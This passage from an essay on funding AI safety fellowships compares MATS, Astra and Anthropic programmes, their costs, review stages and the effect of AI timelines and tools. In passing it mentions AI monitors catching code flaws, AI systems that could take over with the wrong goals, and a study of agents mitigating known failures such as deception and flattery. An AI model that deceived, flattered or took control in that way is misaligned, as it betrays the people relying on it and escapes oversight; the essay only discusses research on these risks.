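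Even a long grant eventually comes up for renewal, and researchers who expect reviewers to dislike risk may avoid risky work from the start. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) measured risk in four ways, including whether scientists had moved away from their earlier work and whether their research stood out from the rest of their field. On every measure, the NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, after adjusting for differences between the scientists, their institutions and their grants. The penalty was larger for new investigators. They studied more than 100,000 grants from 1980 to 2015, far more data than any fellowship programme could collect.

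NIH renewals are much more competitive than fellowship extensions such as those at MATS, with only about 20% of renewal applications succeeding in a given year. The new investigators in the study also had their own laboratories and several years of results to show. Still, if reviewers are harder on newcomers who take risks even at that stage, fellows have reason to worry about how reviewers will judge an unfinished project after ten weeks.

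Programmes could avoid this review by promising all the money at the start, but they would then have to keep paying for projects that had clearly failed. Manso's best contract sometimes does that, because the promise makes people willing to explore. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) emphasises the advantages of staged grants, which release money in steps and encourage researchers to use it productively. A main term followed by an extension is a staged grant with an unusually short first stage. Capecchi had four years to gather evidence before reviewers decided whether to renew his grant, and with only ten weeks he would probably have had nothing to show them.

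## Would a longer commitment from the start work better?

A programme can also offer a longer term from the start, before the researcher chooses a question. In August 2026, MATS opened applications for a Residency of up to two years. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, has replaced a short term and extension with a single five-month term, and Anthropic has launched a Residency of up to six months. These programmes accept very different kinds of people, and only the MATS Residency is aimed mainly at questions that take years.

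### The MATS Residency

MATS will take up to 30 residents a year for six to 24 months each. It will pay them $155,000 to $285,000 a year, depending on experience and the cost of living, with health insurance, pension contributions and no fixed limit on compute. MATS says it wants to support foundational work that takes "years, not weeks". The first residents start in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

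Applicants choose one of three tracks:

| Track | Length | Intended for | Special feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 6 to 24 months | Experienced people moving into AI safety or waiting for a job there | Help with finding a post |
| Anchor | 1 to 2 years | Researchers who want a staff post instead of a PhD or postdoc | Formal review after 12 months |
| Incubation | 6 to 24 months | Founders of research agendas or organisations | Outside panel after the first block of work |

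Former fellows can use the Bridge track as a kind of extension. MATS mentions alumni who can't yet join a frontier lab because of visas or hiring cycles. But a fellow who wants to work on a larger question would probably fit the Anchor track better. Anchor residents spend their first four weeks writing a research agenda and get feedback on it within six weeks. Four weeks is a third of a MATS fellow's main term, but less than a tenth of even the shortest Anchor appointment.

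MATS also looks for large questions that take years to produce results, and judges proposals above all by how much they could reduce catastrophic risk. Applicants don't need a PhD or publications, but they do need two references and a substantial piece of earlier work. On the Anchor track, they must also show that they can make progress on an open-ended problem. Few people could show that before their first fellowship, so the Residency mostly suits researchers who have already proved themselves elsewhere.

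Even then, the commitment has conditions. Residents work in blocks of about 12 weeks, and at the end of each they submit a summary of their work, the evidence it produced and their aims for the next block. A panel reviews the summary for demonstrated progress, and MATS says advisers may make recommendations on "continued support". MATS also says the Residency lets people take risks even when results differ from expectations, but it doesn't explain whether a poor review can end a residency early, or what happens to Anchor residents who haven't made strong progress after a year.

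The panel's role matters a great deal to someone with a risky question. If the panel can stop the funding, a resident with a two-year project faces the first funding decision after about 12 weeks, just as a fellow does. If it only decides what help the resident needs, the resident has much more freedom than a fellow to fail early. Applicants should ask whether the panel can stop the funding before they choose a project.

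### Shorter promises at Constellation and Anthropic

Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* now lasts five months and pays $8,400 a month, plus about $15,000 a month for compute on its empirical stream. The January 2026 cohort had a main term that ended on 31 March, followed by a three-month extension. The five-month format is slightly shorter than those two periods together, but every fellow can count on all of it. In the cohort that started in September 2026, host organisations pitch projects to the empirical fellows, who choose one with their mentors (*Constellation's Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*), knowing that they have about 22 weeks.

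Constellation could usefully compare the questions fellows chose before and after the change. Its headline result is about careers, with over 80% of the first cohort now working full-time in AI safety. At least one large project began under the old format. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean started working with Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra on a scenario that became *AI 2027*, and they later co-founded the AI Futures Project. A short term was evidently enough to start the scenario, though they finished it elsewhere.

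Anthropic's Fellows Program began with a six-month pilot and now lasts four months. In between, Anthropic tried a term of about two months, with an extension of up to four more "based on progress and performance". Anthropic reports that over 65% of all fellows have published work from the programme, but that figure combines all cohorts, so it can't show which length worked best.

The new Anthropic Residency is for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI safety. They can ask for six weeks, three months or six months, at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Six months therefore costs $175,000 to $250,000, more than a year at the bottom of the MATS range. Anthropic wants residents to be ready for full-time AI research by the end, and its researchers outline the problems they work on. The residency may bring excellent people into the field, but it gives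 them little room to pursue a large question of their own.

| Programme | Time promised at the start | Pay per month | Who proposes the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship, early 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 | Mentor or fellow |
| Astra, empirical stream | 5 months | $8,400 | Usually the host |
| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | About $29,000 to $42,000 | Anthropic |
| MATS Residency | 6 to 24 months, with reviews | About $13,000 to $24,000 | The resident |

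### What a promise costs

The main advantage of a short term is that a programme can test people before spending more on them. Twelve months of a MATS extension at $7,680 a month cost $92,160 in stipend, while a three-month first term at $6,400 a month costs $19,200. For the same money as a further year for one newcomer, a programme could try out almost five.

These figures leave out compute, housing and staff. MATS offers $24,000 of compute in a first term. Counting that, and compute for the extension at the same monthly rate, would lower the ratio to about 4.4. The first-term stipend has also risen. In autumn 2026, MATS paid $5,000 a month for ten weeks, and at that rate a year's extension would cost as much as eight first terms. A promised year also uses more of mentors' time, which may be scarcer than money.

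How much a programme saves by testing people first depends on how many it then turns away, and MATS turns away only about a fifth of extension applicants. The table shows the total stipends for 100 fellows who all want to stay.

| Length of extension | Decide after the main term, keep 80 | Promise it to all 100 | Extra cost of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $5.6 million | $6.5 million | 16% |
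| 12 months | $9.3 million | $11.1 million | 20% |

The test saves little money when almost everyone passes. It would save much more in a programme that kept only half its fellows, where promising everyone a year would cost about 70% extra. With a fixed budget, though, even a 20% increase in cost per fellow means admitting about 83 fellows instead of 100, and some of the 17 left out might have been excellent.

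The promise is worth the money only if enough fellows would switch to a large project because of it. In the earlier invented example, a small project was worth 1.3 with a guaranteed six-month extension and a large one was worth 2. With an 80% chance of an extension, the small project is worth 1.2. If the uncertainty had kept every fellow on a small project, the promise would have to raise the average value to about 1.4 to justify costing 16% more, so about one fellow in seven would have to switch. If nobody switched, the programme would pay 16% more for work worth only 8% more.

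One in seven seems achievable, but secure funding has had mixed effects on scientists without permanent jobs. The calculation also treats all fellows alike. If the 20 whom the programme would have rejected were likely to achieve little, the promise is less worthwhile. MATS's plan scores are too weakly related to later results to show whether that is the case, and mentors may know things about fellows that the scores don't measure.

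### Designs in between

The simplest compromise between a ten-week trial and a two-year commitment would be to decide on the extension earlier. This can make things worse if the decision still depends on results. Under Anthropic's two-month version, someone with a large project had even less time to show progress than a MATS fellow. The programme would have to decide in week two or three, when the fellow proposes a question and before they commit to it. It would know very little about the fellow by then, so it would have to rely on the mentor's opinion and the application. None of the large fellowships seems to have tried this.

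Judging a plan by the question it asks would help at any point in the term. The MATS Residency does this at admission but checks for progress in later reviews. Other programs could also borrow from its Incubation track, where applicants write a plan for their first 90 days and state what evidence would make them revise, pause or stop the project.

The hypothetical fellow with the monitor could have written such a condition in week two, planning to drop the original monitor and study when written reasoning is reliable if a monitor that reads only the code caught at least 75 of the 100 flaws. When the simpler monitor catches 79, the fellow stops work on the original. A reviewer who had read the plan would see that the fellow ran the right test and acted on it, even though a reviewer looking only for a successful method would see a failure. Setting a condition like this works less well for theory,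 where nobody may be able to say in advance what would count as failure.

A guaranteed minimum would protect fellows who are turned down for an extension. Giving 20 of them three more months would add $460,800 in stipends, raising the cost of the present system with six-month extensions by about 8%. Each would then have about 25 weeks in total, which is too short for the 36-week project in the example but enough to get some results and wait for a grant decision without living on savings. Astra's flat five months is the closest any programme has come to such a guarantee, though it offers no further extension to fellows who do well.

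Another option is to reserve part of the extension for a second project. A fellow with 12 months could spend three finishing the first paper and nine on a larger or different question, which is long enough for the 36-week project. Some fellows in Nanda's MATS stream publish a second paper during their extension, but they have no time set aside for it. The rule would need enforcing, since a fellow under pressure to publish could easily describe a few more experiments on the first paper as a new project. At the end of month three, someone outside the project could check whether the second question is really larger than the first. Fellows whose first project is growing should be exempt.

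Of these four changes, the stopping conditions are probably the best to try first. They take almost no extra resources, and a fellow can use them whether or not the extension comes through. But they don't give the fellow more time, so someone with a question that needs nine months would still need one of the other changes.

### Would the research arrive too late?

The most serious objection to longer appointments is that AI may advance too quickly for them. A resident who starts a two-year project in early 2027 will finish in early 2029, and others will then need time to use the result. If AI systems have become dangerous by then, a modest safeguard from 2027 could have been more useful than the longer project.

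The strength of this objection depends on AI forecasts, which vary widely. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the median date for transformative AI at 2038. He means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives about a 10% chance that it arrives within three years. Kokotajlo, whose forecast Ord also discusses, thinks there is a 27% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2028. In the invented example, the large project is the better choice unless the chance that it arrives too late exceeds 35%. It is therefore the better choice under both forecasts, though only narrowly under Kokotajlo's, and someone who expects faster progress should prefer the small project.

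The objection is also much weaker against a nine-month commitment than against a two-year one. A fellow who starts a 36-week project in January 2027 finishes in September. Most of the projects that a ten-week term rules out are about this long, and an argument about decade-long research is a poor reason to reject them.

Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that research can be worthwhile even if humans can't finish it in time, because AI systems could take it over. People can direct those systems better if they already understand the problem, so a half-developed theory is better than none. Without it, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. The argument applies best to subjects like decision theory, which have few uses in the short term.

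Commenters on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* raised several objections to this reply. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody has to decide to use AI labour on the unfinished agenda, so a researcher whose ideas the leading labs don't respect may have worked for nothing. johnswentworth thought outside researchers could use publicly available models. But Lucas Teixeira expected labs to keep much of their computing power for their own research, and Thane Ruthenis thought they might stop offering their best models to the public.

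Charbel-Raphaël accepted that some preparation is better than none, but guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. Theory takes time away from testing existing systems and from policy, and a flawed theory could send AI researchers in the wrong direction. A tenfold reduction would cut the large project in the example from 2 to 0.2, far below the small one.

*If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* offers a different defence. If no short-term approach can reduce the risk, researchers lose nothing by attempting something larger, even if they will probably run out of time. The argument is valid, but it depends on a very pessimistic assumption and doesn't apply to a fellow who thinks monitors or better training have even a small chance of helping.

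Nesov's argument seems right, but it supports keeping thorough records more than it supports long appointments. If the main value of a project is that someone else, human or AI, can take it over, the researcher should write down definitions, failed attempts and reasons for each choice as they go. Reviewers could reward these records at 12 weeks even when the resident has no finished result. Jurkovic also suggests leaving engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering much less work.

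### What AI tools change

AI tools are already shortening some parts of a project, so a question that needed an extension in 2024 may now fit into a main term. The size of the effect is hard to measure. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with a coding assistant in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same tasks without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) gives time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times, but its author regards these as an upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

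Part of the reason is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR's (2026) survey of technical workers gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard. The dashboard would have taken far longer to build without AI, but it may matter little to the project. Controlled trials have also become difficult because more developers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI, so METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments.

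Even a very large speedup in coding doesn't shorten a whole project by the same factor. Suppose the 36-week project has 20 weeks of programming and experiments and 16 weeks of reading, thinking, meeting the mentor and writing. If AI makes the first part three times as fast, the project takes about 23 weeks, slightly longer than an Astra term. If AI makes it 13 times as fast, the project still takes more than 17 weeks, too long for any ten- or twelve-week term. AI can speed up some of the reading and writing too, but the fellow still has to understand the results and decide what to do next.

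Human attention is already a limit at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half their working week. A fellow who meets a mentor once a week is likely to reach this limit sooner than an experienced employee, because the fellow is still learning which results to trust.

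AI can now do some alignment research with little human direction. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, that public tests already measure. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with human ideas didn't improve their results.

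Eight hours is far shorter than a fellowship, so this doesn't show that the agents would beat a fellow with ten weeks. The agents also worked on problems with a clear score. Chen and colleagues contrast these with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, where people might not notice mistakes made by an AI doing the research. But short terms push fellows towards questions that have a clear score and give quick feedback. As AI gets better at those, a fellow who spends ten weeks on one adds less, and the harder questions that need longer appointments become a better use of human time.
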